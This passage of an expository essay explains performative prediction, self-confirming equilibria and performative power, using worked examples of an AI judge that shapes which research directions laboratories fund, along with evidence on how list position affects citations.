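A has more merit, but without a penalty, B ends up with the higher score. Both forecasts exactly match the payoffs, 1.25 for A and 1.75 for B, so more retraining would not reverse the order. A penalty of δ = 1 restores the merit order because it weakens feedback relative to merit. Any δ above 0.53 would do this, while a smaller one would leave B ahead. To find that threshold, the laboratory has to know s and β for both directions, which it was hoping the judge would help it estimate. It could choose a very large δ to be safe, but then all the scores would be close to zero and small errors in the data could reorder them.

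The merit order isn't always the right one. A should rank first if B leads only because it gets more readers and citations. But if B leads because its engineers produce real findings, a laboratory with more engineers to assign may be right to choose B. The laboratory can't use the stable score to decide, because that score mixes s with β.

The penalty also assumes that a smaller score brings fewer resources, but many selection rules depend only on how the scores compare. If a laboratory divides a fixed number of engineers in proportion to the scores, B gets 58 per cent of them with a score of 1.75 against 1.25, and still gets 58 per cent if both scores are halved. A rule that funds the top tenth of proposals depends only on their ranking.

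For models that only rank, Hardt suggests rescaling the scores after every round to keep their overall size constant. He proves that this produces the merit ranking under positive feedback of any strength, but the simple version of the proof again requires the same β for every direction. Suppose A and B have the same merits as before but three times the feedback, 0.6 and 1.8, and the laboratory rescales the two scores so that their squares sum to 1. The scores settle at about 0.50 for A and 0.87 for B, so rescaling stops them from growing without limit but doesn't correct their order.

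### When the judge's decisions become its labels

The earlier proposal for journal triage, in which a model's confident decisions would become labels for the next model, creates a loop that retraining may not correct. Hardt analyses a very similar loop in language models that train partly on text from earlier versions. If a share λ of the new data comes from the current model and the rest comes from a reliable source, then

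new error = λ × old error

Error here means the gap between the model's probabilities and those of the reliable source, which for a journal would be its human reviewers. If the model makes 90 per cent of decisions on every kind of article, the error falls by a tenth each round. If it makes all of them, λ is 1 and the error never changes.

The average share is misleading for the journal proposal, because human reviewers would see only the articles on which the model was unsure. For any kind of article on which it was always confident, λ would be 1, and retraining would never correct a confident mistake. The journal could avoid this by sending a random tenth of the confident cases to reviewers who don't know the model's prediction. Hardt's result allows that share to shrink over time, as long as the shares from all rounds add up to infinity. Shares of a half, a third, a quarter and so on would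 be enough, but halving the share every round would not.

Keeping old decisions in the training set slows the correction, because it also keeps the earlier models' mistakes. If reviewers supply a tenth of each year's new labels and the journal never discards anything, halving the error eventually takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed.

### Delays, history and shared budgets

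The distribution map leaves out time, because it assumes that the data settle after each deployment and stay the same until the next. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that traffic may adjust to a new navigation system within hours, while borrowers may take years to respond to a new lending model. They know of no solution for a developer who has to wait for real outcomes in the slow cases. Research is one of these cases, because a laboratory may need years to build a team and more years to see what the team finds.

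Their survey describes a simple model of gradual response, in which only part of the population reacts to each new model. Suppose a fifth of the field reacts each year, with s = 1, β = 0.5 and no penalty. The rule for retraining becomes

score(t+1) = 0.8 × score(t) + 0.2 × (1 + 0.5 × score(t)) = 0.2 + 0.9 × score(t)

The score still approaches 2, but after five rounds it has reached only 0.94, compared with 1.94 when everyone reacts at once. The two-round method now gives β = 0.9 and s = 0.2. These values are wrong but happen to imply the correct stable score, so the laboratory could predict the score its judge would settle on and still be badly mistaken about how much of the payoff came from merit.

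The basic theory also assumes that using the same model twice produces the same data twice. In research, the data also depend on earlier decisions. If a laboratory disbands its proof-checking team, it loses people and software, and restoring the old score a year later won't bring them back. Extensions of the theory let the new data depend on the old data as well as on the model. Stability then requires a model and a distribution of data such that the model fits the data and the data no longer change while the model is in use. A field's history can affect which stable combination it reaches, unless the effects of old allocations fade quickly enough.

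Many results also treat each case separately, which Kehrenberg and colleagues note is unrealistic when resources are finite. Hardt's more general equations let one direction's score affect another's payoff, and this can turn a stable loop into an unstable one. Suppose a direction gains 0.7 findings for each point of its own score and loses 0.4 for each point of its rival's. Each direction's own β is safely below 1. Now let the merits be 1.0 and 0.9, with both scores starting equal:

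new gap between the scores = 0.1 + (0.7 + 0.4) × old gap

Over five rounds the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.21, 0.33, 0.46 and 0.61, and it keeps growing faster, while the sum of the scores settles at about 2.7. By round 14 the weaker direction's score is below zero. A director who watched only total output would not notice that the judge was amplifying a small difference in merit until one direction ended.

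Finally, these convergence results need every kind of direction to keep appearing in the data. Hardt allows the judge to make a direction much rarer, because this changes the amount of data about it but not its average payoff. He doesn't allow the judge to eliminate it, because retraining can't correct the judge's score for a direction without new results. The scores also have to vary. If one fixed judge generated the whole record, every direction with the same features received the same score, so we can't tell from the data what a different score would have done. Retraining changes the scores from year to year, but other things change too, which makes the effect of the scores hard to isolate.

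There is very little real evidence on any of these points. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records how a population responded to a series of deployed models. Most experiments in the field take an existing dataset and add an invented rule for how people react.

### Changing a field and learning from it

The calculations so far assume that the judge knows each average payoff exactly. *Performative Prediction* gives a number of records sufficient to keep the judge close to the stable point, but that number rises very steeply with the number of features. With ten-dimensional data, halving the permitted distance from the stable point multiplies the number by about a thousand. A laboratory that completes a few dozen projects a year will never have that many records, although a simple judge may need far fewer than the guarantee requires.

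*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies what a model can learn from a limited sample when people in the sample, in the wider population, or in both react to its predictions. It assumes only that similar models and similar starting data lead to similar new data, without specifying a formula for the reaction. The paper gives an upper limit on how much worse the model could do on the population than on the sample. This limit rises with the share of the sample that reacts. It can also rise with each round of retraining, exponentially if the reactions are strong enough.

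The paper illustrates this with records of 60,147 people in Germany who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, at least one recorded feature had changed for 1,816 of them, or 3 per cent. Treating these changes as reactions to a model's predictions gives a limit of about 0.30 on the gap in error, at 95 per cent confidence. The reactions account for 0.29 of that and the limited sample for 0.01. The limit is large, since a model that gave everyone a 50 per cent chance of staying unemployed would have an error of 0.69 on the same scale. But it is a worst case, and the records contain no actual predictions, so the calculation doesn't measure how much any real model's accuracy suffered.

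Rodemann and colleagues conclude from these limits that there is a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. An employment office that sends more people to training may help more of them, but it will know less about how its model would perform elsewhere. A funder faces the same trade-off when it decides how much of its budget to allocate based on the judge's assessments.

In the worst case, predictions are self-fulfilling in the sample but self-defeating in the population. This could easily happen with a judge of research if β is positive while one laboratory tests the judge internally but negative once forty groups act on its published scores. A larger trial inside the laboratory wouldn't reveal the problem.

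Rodemann and colleagues advise keeping the model that was trained before any deployment, and using later records only to estimate how strongly people react. This gives the tightest guarantee among the models they consider. Hardt's finding that retraining can lead a judge towards merit relies on a particular formula for feedback, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with this advice, which allows for reactions of almost any form. The drawback in research is that the original judge would slowly go out of date even if nobody followed its recommendations. A laboratory could retrain the judge it uses and keep the original running alongside it without acting on the original's scores. A growing disagreement between the two would be a reason to investigate, though it could come from feedback, changes in the field, or both.

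## Directions that are never tried and so never corrected

Retraining can correct a judge's score for a research direction only if someone keeps working on that direction, and the score helps to decide whether anyone does. Suppose half of a laboratory's projects in an established direction succeed. The laboratory then runs four projects in a new direction, where 70 per cent of projects would succeed in the long run, though nobody knows this yet. The judge estimates each direction's success rate from its record, and the laboratory funds the direction with the higher estimate, choosing the new one if they tie. The chance that the new direction has at most one success in its four trials is

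0.3⁴ + 4 × 0.7 × 0.3³ = 0.0081 + 0.0756 ≈ 8.4%

In that case the judge's estimate is 25 per cent or zero, and the laboratory returns permanently to the established direction. It then loses, on average, one success in every five projects. No later result can expose the mistake, because every later project is in the established direction, which succeeds half the time, as the judge predicts.

If the laboratory keeps reconsidering after each project beyond the fourth trial, a run of bad luck can still push the estimate below 50 per cent. When successes are ahead of failures by k, the chance that failures ever take the lead is (0.3 / 0.7)^(k+1), which is 43 per cent for k = 0 and 8 per cent for k = 2. Counting these later runs, the laboratory has a 23 per cent chance of abandoning the better direction at some point.

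The opposite mistake, overestimating a direction, corrects itself. Suppose the new direction succeeds only 30 per cent of the time but starts with three successes in four projects. The laboratory keeps funding it, failures accumulate, and after an average of 7.5 more projects the estimated success rate drops below 50 per cent.

### Beliefs that only have to fit what happened

The laboratory is in what game theorists call a self-confirming equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is the best response to that player's beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct, even about how the others would respond to moves nobody makes. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) keeps the first condition but requires beliefs to be correct only about situations that actually arise. Players see what their opponents did, but not what those opponents would have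 done in other situations, so repeated play never contradicts a false belief about an untried move.

The laboratory is in a game against nature. The laboratory's belief about the established direction is correct and its belief about the new one is wrong. Given both beliefs, its best choice is to stay with the established direction. This is a self-confirming equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because the laboratory would choose differently if its belief about the new direction were correct.

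The judge is also performatively stable, because retraining would not change it. Both concepts describe fixed points, but different errors can go unnoticed in each case. In the biased-coin example, the judge's score changed the success rate. Here a funded project in the new direction succeeds 70 per cent of the time whatever the judge's score, and the score only determines whether anyone sees the result. A judge can therefore keep the laboratory in the worse direction even if it is stable, accurate about every project the laboratory runs, and unable to change any project's chance of success.

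Experiments suggest that people lose a lot through untested beliefs. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, distinguish between losses that players could recognise from their own experience and losses they could discover only by trying something else. Proposers lost three to five times as much in the second way as responders knowingly gave up by rejecting offers. But subjects usually play only about ten rounds, which gives them little reason to experiment.

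According to the same paper, false beliefs probably don't keep businesses' prices stuck, because firms change prices often and get a lot of feedback. Research is probably closer to the ultimatum game, because a laboratory may get only a few chances to try a new direction, and each result can take years.

### Patience and the two-armed bandit

A laboratory that cares about the future has reason to fund a direction with a lower estimate, because the project also provides information. Economists study this trade-off with the two-armed bandit, an imaginary slot machine with two levers whose odds the player has to learn. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, applied it to a shop choosing between prices without knowing how many customers will buy at each. Even if the shop experiments optimally, it may settle on the worse price forever, because each experiment risks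 some of today's profit, and after enough bad luck another one no longer seems worth the cost.

Fudenberg and Levine simulated a player with one lever known to pay off half the time and a new lever with unknown odds. The player follows the best plan given its starting belief. The table shows the share of its time it spends on the better lever. Each period counts half as much as the one before in the "impatient" column and 90 per cent as much in the "patient" column.

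| Believed success rate of new lever | True success rate | Impatient player | Patient player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 10% | 39% |
| 75% | 25% | 6% | 48% |
| 40% | 60% | 0% | 51% |
| 25% | 75% | 0% | 0% |

In the first two rows, the player overrates the new lever, tries it, and gradually corrects its estimate. In the last two, the player underrates it. In the third row, the patient player believes the lever pays off 40 per cent of the time, tries it, and often discovers its value. Neither player ever tries the lever in the last row.

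The belief in the last row carries about as much weight as a record of one success and three failures, the most common unlucky record in the four-trial example. So even a fairly patient laboratory could rationally drop the better direction. At the higher level of patience, the best plan is roughly to stop once failures outnumber successes by two. If the laboratory followed this rule from the fourth trial onwards, its total risk of abandoning the better direction would fall from 23 to 15 per cent.

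### Sargent's account of American inflation

US inflation rose sharply from the 1960s into the 1970s and fell abruptly in the early 1980s, when Paul Volcker chaired the Federal Reserve. In *The Conquest of American Inflation* (1999), the economist Thomas Sargent asked whether a government with a wrong model of the economy could have produced both the rise and the fall.

As in the earlier Phillips curve example, only inflation that people don't expect reduces unemployment in the model. With the numbers in QuantEcon's *Adaptive Learning and Escape Dynamics*, an online lecture that replicates Sargent's simulations, the true relation is, apart from random shocks,

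unemployment = 5 − (inflation − expected inflation)

The government ignores expectations and believes that unemployment = 10 − inflation. It wants to minimize the sum of the squares of unemployment and inflation, so it aims for 5 per cent inflation and expects 5 per cent unemployment. The public comes to expect 5 per cent inflation, and unemployment is 5 per cent, as the government predicted. If inflation accidentally reaches 6 per cent, the surprise lowers unemployment to 4 per cent, which also fits the government's equation.

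The government wrongly believes that zero inflation, a policy it never tries, would mean 10 per cent unemployment. Unemployment would still be 5 per cent once the public expected zero inflation. The accidental changes in inflation don't reveal this error because they never change what people expect. Sargent and Söderström's summary, *The conquest of American inflation* (2000), calls this an "experimentation trap".

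Whether the government escapes depends on how it learns. If it re-estimates its equation every period and gives all past data equal weight, inflation stays near 5 per cent. If it gives more weight to recent data, chance shocks can make inflation look less useful for reducing unemployment. The government then lowers inflation a little, the public starts to expect less, and unemployment stays about the same. These new data make inflation look even less useful, so the government lowers it again, until inflation is close to zero. The escape isn't permanent, because surprises still affect unemployment. The government eventually rediscovers this short-run relation and tries to exploit it, and inflation slowly rises again.

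In QuantEcon's simulation, an observation loses half its weight after about 27 periods. Inflation was below 2 per cent in 77 per cent of the 1,000 periods, and no large shock was needed to bring it down. But the simulated government observed inflation and unemployment every period, whereas a research direction with no projects provides no new data to reinterpret. A judge that favours recent data may therefore find it harder to correct its neglect of a direction.

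Sargent's account is much less secure as history. Sargent and Söderström found that the model fits actual inflation badly, with large errors from 1973 to 1990 even in the better version. They argued that the errors partly support their story, because the estimated model implied that inflation should be reduced in the late 1970s. They also hoped the story was wrong, since it implies that high inflation will return. *Escaping Nash and volatile inflation*, a 2007 Bank of England working paper, describes this forecast as probably unfounded because the model leaves out major changes in how central banks work.

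Later models give false beliefs a different role. According to Fudenberg and Levine, Sargent, Williams and Zha concluded that a self-confirming equilibrium could explain neither the acceleration of inflation in the 1970s nor its fall in the 1980s. In their model, shocks in the 1970s misled policymakers, who then revised their beliefs continuously. Primiceri's *Why Inflation Rose and Fell* reverses part of Sargent's account. In its model, inflation is low in the self-confirming equilibrium and high when policymakers underestimate both how persistent inflation is and the unemployment rate to which the economy naturally returns.

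It is even disputed whether economists held the belief that the story requires. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* notes Forder's 2014 argument that later writers invented the idea that the profession saw inflation and unemployment as a menu to choose from.

QuantEcon's lecture *The Lost Conquest* presents a 2025 paper by Sargent and Williams that applies the same idea to the Federal Reserve's slow response to inflation after the pandemic. For decades the Fed had reacted firmly to inflation, so rises faded quickly. Someone fitting a model to those years could mistake the effect of the Fed's reactions for a natural tendency of inflation to fade, and so conclude that the Fed should wait. In the lecture's simulation, a Fed that still held its beliefs from 2000 would have raised interest rates well above 4 per cent before the real Fed moved at all. Sargent and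 Williams acknowledge a rival explanation based on government finances.

### When every available model is wrong

The government in Sargent's model can adjust its equation, but it never considers one that includes expectations. More data will therefore help it find the best equation without expectations, which is still wrong. Sargent (2008) warned that in a self-confirming equilibrium, a wrong model can persist and influence policy if it matches the historical data.

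*Berk–Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) defines an equilibrium for this situation. Each player chooses the best action given its beliefs, and believes only in the models that come closest to the truth on the data its actions generate. "Closest" means the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A different action would generate different data, which a different wrong model might fit best.

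Suppose a laboratory has ten engineers and keeps at least two on each of two directions, compression and proof checking. The other six join whichever direction has more findings per engineer. Compression yields one finding per engineer. Proof checking yields n²/4 findings from n engineers, because they help one another. The judge, however, assumes that findings per engineer in each direction stay the same no matter how many engineers work on it.

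| Engineers on compression | Engineers on proof checking | Judge's estimate for proof checking, per engineer | Total findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 0.5 | 9 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 18 |

If the laboratory starts in the first row, proof checking yields half a finding per engineer, and the judge recommends keeping that team small. It predicts that moving six engineers to it would reduce the total from 9 to 6, but the move would double the total. If the laboratory starts in the second row, the judge recommends staying there. Following either recommendation produces data that agree with it, so the laboratory can stay in the first row for years even while it keeps working on proof checking.

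Small changes in team size could reveal the problem. If the proof-checking team alternates between two and three engineers, it produces 1 and 2.25 findings. The best-fitting constant rate is about 0.67 per engineer, still too low for the team to be given more staff. But the judge now overestimates the smaller team's output and underestimates the larger team's every time. An analyst who looked for patterns in the errors could notice that larger teams did better than predicted, but retraining the same kind of model would never fix the errors.

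Caution can also keep a funder from trying a new direction and learning how often it succeeds. Suppose a funder knows that an established direction succeeds 50 per cent of the time, and thinks a new one succeeds either 40 or 70 per cent of the time, with equal probability. A funder that goes by the average will try the new direction, because its average is 55 per cent, but one that goes by the worst case will refuse, because 40 per cent is less than 50.

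*Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2015) proved that the set of self-confirming equilibria grows as people become more averse to unknown odds. This happens because experience removes uncertainty about the odds of a familiar choice but not about those of an untried one. A funder that avoids untried research directions might regard its caution as good stewardship, and its record would never show what those directions could have produced.

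### Whole communities that give up too soon

The philosopher Kevin Zollman used simulations to study whether a scientific community can make the same mistake. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), each simulated scientist repeatedly uses whichever of two methods currently seems better, then learns from their own results and those of the scientists they are connected to. Communities with fewer connections took longer to agree but were more likely to agree on the better method. In a highly connected community, everyone sees the same unlucky early results and may abandon the better method together.

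The four-trial example can show why. Suppose three groups each run four projects in the new direction. If they pool their 12 results, they will all abandon it if there are fewer than six successes, which has a 3.9 per cent chance. If they judge separately, the chance that all three abandon it is only 0.084³, or about 0.06 per cent, but there is a 23 per cent chance that at least one does. Without communication, that group won't learn of its mistake from the others. Judging separately therefore makes it more likely that some group will keep producing evidence about the direction, though each group judges less accurately because it has fewer results.

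Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) used research on stomach ulcers as a historical example. In 1954, a study that failed to find bacteria in the stomachs of more than 1,000 patients helped turn researchers away from the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. The idea was revived in the 1980s by evidence supporting it. The paper's simulations showed that strong initial convictions could keep some scientists working on an unpopular method, but that combining strong convictions with little communication could keep scientists divided for too long.

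In *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) later found that less communication helps mainly in models where learning is hard, with few scientists, little data in each round and two methods of nearly equal quality. They concluded that telling scientists to communicate less is poor advice. More data also helps in the laboratory example, where running 20 initial trials instead of four lowers the chance that fewer than half succeed from 8.4 to 1.7 per cent.

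In *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*, Frey and Šešelja (2020) changed several of Zollman's assumptions about how scientists interact and choose theories, and found that the effect of communication varied greatly across conditions. The simulations are good evidence that sensible scientists can abandon a better theory together, but they are little help in estimating how often this happens or choosing how connected a field should be.

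### Ways out of the trap, and their costs

The most direct remedy is forced exploration, which means funding some projects that the judge would reject, for example through lotteries among sound proposals. Suppose the new direction has succeeded in one of four projects, and the laboratory then gives it one of its 20 projects each year. The estimate would take 7.5 years on average to rise above 50 per cent. This is slow, but the other 19 projects carry on as before.

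Retesting loses many more successes if the laboratory doesn't know which rejected direction deserves another chance. Suppose it has rejected ten, one with a true success rate of 70 per cent and nine with 30 per cent. Giving each of them one project a year uses half of the laboratory's 20 projects and loses 1.6 successes a year, or 12 over 7.5 years. Moving all 20 projects to the good direction would then gain four successes a year and recover the loss in three years.

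Individual scientists may have too little reason to try neglected directions, since a failed experiment sets them back while everyone can learn from it. *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature* (Kummerfeld and Zollman, 2016) uses simulations to argue that encouraging unpopular, risky research can sometimes improve on what scientists would choose by themselves.

Exploration on too small a scale can also give the wrong answer. Fudenberg and Levine describe an agency that sets rules for two countries competing for foreign investment. A country can offer the investor a monopoly, which earns the investor 2 and the country 1, or insist on competition, which earns the investor 1 and the country 3. If only one country insists on competition, the investor puts everything into the other, so trials in one country at a time would strengthen the agency's mistaken belief that competition is worthless.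 If both insisted on it, the investor would still come, because earning 1 is better than earning nothing, and the combined earnings of the investor and the country would be 4 in each country instead of 3.

A laboratory that puts two engineers on proof checking has the same problem. A useful trial would need a larger team, and perhaps other laboratories to build the tools the team depends on, so it could cost far more than one extra project.

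Keeping several groups independent reduces the chance that they all give up on a direction at once. It also duplicates work, slows agreement, and keeps some groups on a worse direction for longer than if they shared results. Groups that follow the same judge are not fully independent, even if they never communicate, because one mistaken score may lead all of them to drop a direction.

Evidence from outside the judge's own record can sometimes correct a mistaken judgment with less effort than a trial. The agency in the investment example could avoid its mistake without a trial if it knew the investor's profits, because it could then work out that the investor would accept competition in both countries. A laboratory might learn from another group's results, or from a good explanation of why a method failed in its first four trials. But the other group may have had better equipment or published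 only its successes, and the explanation may be wrong. Checking this takes expert time and may require the experiments that the laboratory hoped to avoid.

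## Measuring how far one laboratory's choices move a field

A laboratory that drops a research direction can still learn about it from other groups, unless those groups follow its lead and drop it too. It therefore matters how far one laboratory's choices move everyone else. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a way to measure this kind of influence, which they designed for digital platforms such as video sites. Performative power is the largest average change that one actor's available actions can cause in a population:

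P = maximum over actions f in F of (1/|U|) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

The sum runs over every member u of the population U. F is the set of actions open to the actor, z(u) is what member u does now, and z_f(u) is what u would do if the actor took action f. The function dist measures how far apart z(u) and z_f(u) are, and E averages over chance.

Suppose a field has 200 research groups, and a large laboratory releases free tools for compressing models. Because of the release, 40 groups move 30 per cent of their effort into compression, and the other 160 change nothing. The average shift is

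(40 × 0.30 + 160 × 0) / 200 = 0.06

This is a lower bound on the laboratory's power over effort, because some other action might have moved the groups further.

### Population, actions, distance and outcome

The result depends heavily on who is counted. Among the 40 groups alone, the average shift is 0.30. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that power over a whole population is at least the power over one part of it times that part's share of the population. Here that is 0.30 × 0.2, or 0.06 again, so someone who could observe only the 40 groups would still have a lower bound for all 200. Counting groups also gives a team of three the same weight as a team of three hundred. If the 40 groups employed 60 per cent of the field's researchers, the average shift per researcher would be 0.18.

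The kind of power being measured depends on the action set. The set could include everything the laboratory might do, such as hiring away half of the field's senior researchers. To isolate the power of the laboratory's judge, the measurer would include only changes to the judge's published scores.

The calculation above measured distance as the share of effort that moved. Adding up the absolute changes in every direction's share would instead give 0.12, because each move counts twice, once where the effort left and once where it arrived. With either measure, moves into and out of a direction don't cancel. If 20 groups moved into compression and 20 moved out to avoid the crowd, total effort on compression would stay the same, but the average shift would still be 0.06. Performative power therefore can't be negative, although β can.

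The outcome probably matters most. Here are some invented responses to the same release.

| Outcome | Response | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 40 groups move 30% of staff time | 0.06 |
| Citations | 160 groups replace 2% of their references | 0.016 |
| Hiring | 10 groups fill one post in ten with a different kind of specialist | 0.005 |
| Compute | 40 groups move half of their computing time | 0.10 |

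The result also depends on the date of measurement, because compute can move within days while hiring may take years. A small average can hide a large effect on one paper. If each of the 160 groups writes one paper with 50 references, one of them to the laboratory's announcement, the average shift is only 0.016, but the announcement gains 160 citations and a judge trained on citations would rate it as a great success.

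Hardt and colleagues stress that power isn't the same as harm. If the tools led 40 groups to a better method, the laboratory used its power well.

### Learning and steering

Hardt and colleagues use an identity to separate learning from steering, the two ways a deployed model can reach a low error. Let R(φ, θ) be the average loss of model θ on the data that arise while model φ is in use. Then

error of θ after deployment = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)]

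R(φ, θ) measures how well the new model fits existing data, which is learning. The bracketed term measures how much the error changes because the new model changes the data, which is steering.

The biased coin example from the discussion of retraining shows how they trade off. The example starts from data collected before there was any judge and gives the following errors.

| Judge | Error on existing data | Change from steering | Error after deployment |
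|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before deployment | 0.210 | −0.016 | 0.194 |
| Performatively optimal | 0.228 | −0.044 | 0.183 |

The optimal judge fits the existing data worse but more than makes up for it by steering.

Hardt and colleagues prove that an actor with little power can gain little this way. If the loss changes by at most L when the data move by one unit, then

error after training on existing data ≤ lowest possible error + 4LP

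No action can move the data by more than P on average from where they are now, so the data under any two models differ by at most 2P, and any model's error on one set differs from its error on the other by at most 2LP. The model that looked best on the existing data may therefore do up to 2LP worse after deployment than before, and the best possible model may do up to 2LP better, which gives the 4LP limit. In the coin example, a judge can change any direction's chance of success by at most 10 percentage points, so P is 0.1 and L is 1. The limit is 0.4, but the actual gap is about 0.01. The theorem is therefore more useful for ruling out steering by a weak actor than for estimating how much a strong one gains.

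A powerful laboratory can improve its forecasts by making the field more predictable. Suppose 200 groups will each adopt method A or method B next year, with half choosing each, and nobody can tell which groups will choose which. The best forecast gives every group a 50 per cent chance of choosing A, and its average squared error is 0.25. The laboratory then releases free tools that work only with method A, and 90 per cent of groups adopt A. A forecast of 90 per cent for every group now has an error of 0.09, almost two-thirds lower, although neither the laboratory nor the judge making its forecasts has learned which method is better.

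This could happen without anyone intending it if the laboratory keeps whichever combination of judge and releases comes with the most accurate forecasts. Testing the judge on groups that the releases didn't reach would help show how much of the improvement came from learning.

### Monopoly, outside options and competition

Hardt and colleagues also study power in a simple market where people change their behaviour to win a favourable decision. A person will spend at most the difference between the value of that decision and the value of their best alternative. Suppose a grant is worth ten weeks of work to a research group, and another funder offers one worth seven. The group will spend at most three weeks reshaping its proposal to suit the first funder. If the other funder closes, the limit rises to ten weeks. A monopoly can therefore have a lot of power. It has the most when it can set a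 separate rule for each person, because under a single rule not everyone will spend up to their limit.

Competition can remove performative power completely. In the model, two firms offer perfect substitutes, and each has already set the lowest standard it can afford. If one raises its standard, everyone switches to the other and behaves as before.

The result about outside options probably carries over to research funding and compute. It fits evidence from the US National Institutes of Health that losing one grant had a small effect on output, plausibly because many applicants found money elsewhere. The result about two competitors is much less likely to carry over to laboratories, because a research group can use both laboratories' ideas and tools, and a release can change what the group works on even if it has never been a customer of either.

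Competing laboratories can also move a field a long way together when neither has much power by itself. Suppose two laboratories both promote compression, and promotion by either one is enough to move the 40 groups into it. If only one stopped, the groups would still move, so each laboratory's power, measured separately, is zero. If both stopped, the average shift would be 0.06.

Hardt and colleagues also find that when many firms share one population equally, each has less power as the number of firms grows, and their models approach a performatively stable point. If all the firms colluded, they would together have as much power as a monopoly. Laboratories that follow the same judge might have some of this combined power without any agreement, since one change to the judge would alter all their choices at once. In that case, the judge's developer may have more performative power than any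 laboratory that uses it.

### Swapping search results

A causal estimate for one action is enough to give a lower bound on performative power, because performative power is the largest effect that any action could have. For platforms that rank items, Hardt and colleagues suggest using the effect of display position. Suppose a website shows two items in order of score, and a small change to the scores can swap them. If the swap makes a viewer 10 percentage points less likely to choose the item that was on top, the website's power over that choice is at least 0.10.

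Their example is a 2015 study of search advertising by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam, who used a regression discontinuity in the scores that determine an advertisement's position. An advertisement in first place received 0.0048 more clicks each time it appeared than it would have received in second place. This difference is small in absolute terms but is about 21 per cent of the average click rate in second place.

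In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) ran an experiment on web search that did not need Google's cooperation. Their browser extension rearranged the results of each search before the user saw them, choosing the arrangement at random. Over five months, 85 volunteers produced 45,625 usable clicks, almost all on Google.

Moving the top result down one place cut its click rate from 43 to 24 per cent, so Google's power over whether these users clicked it was at least 0.19. Moving it down two places cut the rate by 27 percentage points. In searches that brought up shopping boxes, the top result lost 66 per cent of its clicks when it moved down a place and advertisements and shopping boxes were added above it. However, those searches were only 3.2 per cent of the total, and the volunteers were people the researchers could easily recruit, so the exact figures may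 not hold for other users.

In every order that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tried, the first result received the most clicks on average. Someone who used the clicks to check a ranking would therefore find support for several different rankings. The clicks still contained some information about relevance, because Google's original top result received more clicks in first place than the other results did there. To recover that information, an analyst must know how each result performs in different positions.

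The same method could help measure the power of an AI assistant that recommends papers. Suppose a fifth of the reading in a field starts from one assistant's list, and swapping papers on that list has the same effect as swapping results on Google. The assistant's power over whether readers in the field open its top paper would then be at least 0.2 × 0.19, or about 0.04.

Extrapolating from individual readers to a whole field requires assuming that readers don't affect one another. This is reasonable for clicks on a search page, because people rarely see what others clicked. But researchers see what others publish, and they may join a busy topic or avoid it. An experiment on individual readers could therefore underestimate or overestimate the effect of the assistant changing everyone's list.

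### Papers at the top of a list

Two services that announce new papers provide evidence closer to research. In the early 2000s, arXiv listed each day's papers roughly in the order it received them, starting just after a 16:00 deadline. Many astrophysicists therefore aimed to submit just after the deadline. From 2002 to early 2007, the ten minutes after the deadline brought in at least five times as many astrophysics papers as any ten-minute period outside the first half hour.

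Papers at the top of the list went on to get more citations, but their authors may have made a special effort to promote their best work. Haque and Ginsparg (2009) tried to separate the two explanations by looking at papers that reached the top without an early submission, for instance because nobody had submitted right after the deadline. They found these increases in the median for papers in first place, relative to papers lower down:

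| Field | Citations, all papers in first place | Citations, first place by accident | Downloads, all papers in first place | Downloads, first place by accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | 83% | 44% | 82% | 53% |
| High-energy physics theory | 50% | 38% | 61% | 44% |
| High-energy physics phenomenology | 100% | 71% | 58% | 46% |

Self-selection therefore explains a large part of the advantage, especially in astrophysics. There, papers submitted in the first ten minutes had a median of 20 citations, compared with 9 for those submitted after the first half hour. Comparing the papers an AI judge recommends with those it doesn't would have the same problem, because a good judge would also put better papers at the top.

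The accidental group is not a perfect experiment either, because a paper is more likely to reach first place by accident on a quiet day, when every paper on the list may get more attention. Still, the remaining effect lasted surprisingly long, since a paper held its position for one day and the citations accumulated over several years. Haque and Ginsparg suggest that extra readers may have led to a few early citations, which then attracted more.

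The weekly email of new papers from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) provides a cleaner test. In *It's Good to Be First*, Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues (2017) found that the order of papers was effectively random because it depended on when staff finished their checks. Authors could not predict this, and no one had ever asked the employee who made the list for a better place. Feenberg and colleagues compared papers within the same week and found that first place brought about 33 per cent more views, 30 per cent more downloads and 27 per cent more citations. They think the most likely reason is that busy readers look at only the first few papers. The last paper also got more views and downloads, but its citations did not clearly increase.

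The average paper in the NBER sample had about 14 citations, so being listed first added three or four. Among the astrophysics papers whose positions were accidental, being in the top three rather than tenth or lower added three citations at the median. Tong and colleagues trained their judge only on pairs of papers at least eight citations apart, so a high position on one day's list would rarely create a training pair by itself, though it could push a pair already near that threshold over it. An AI assistant that recommended the same paper every day for a year might have a much larger effect, but neither study tested repeated exposure.

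These experiments show that a ranking can change what researchers read and cite, but not that it changes what they study next. Adding a reference takes a minute, while changing topic can mean new equipment, new staff and years of work, so a ranking could affect citations much more than it affects what researchers work on.

### AI and the topics researchers study

Some evidence links AI use to a change in research topics. Hao, Xu, Li and Evans found in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026) that scientists who used AI published more papers and received more citations, while AI-assisted research as a whole covered a narrower range of topics.

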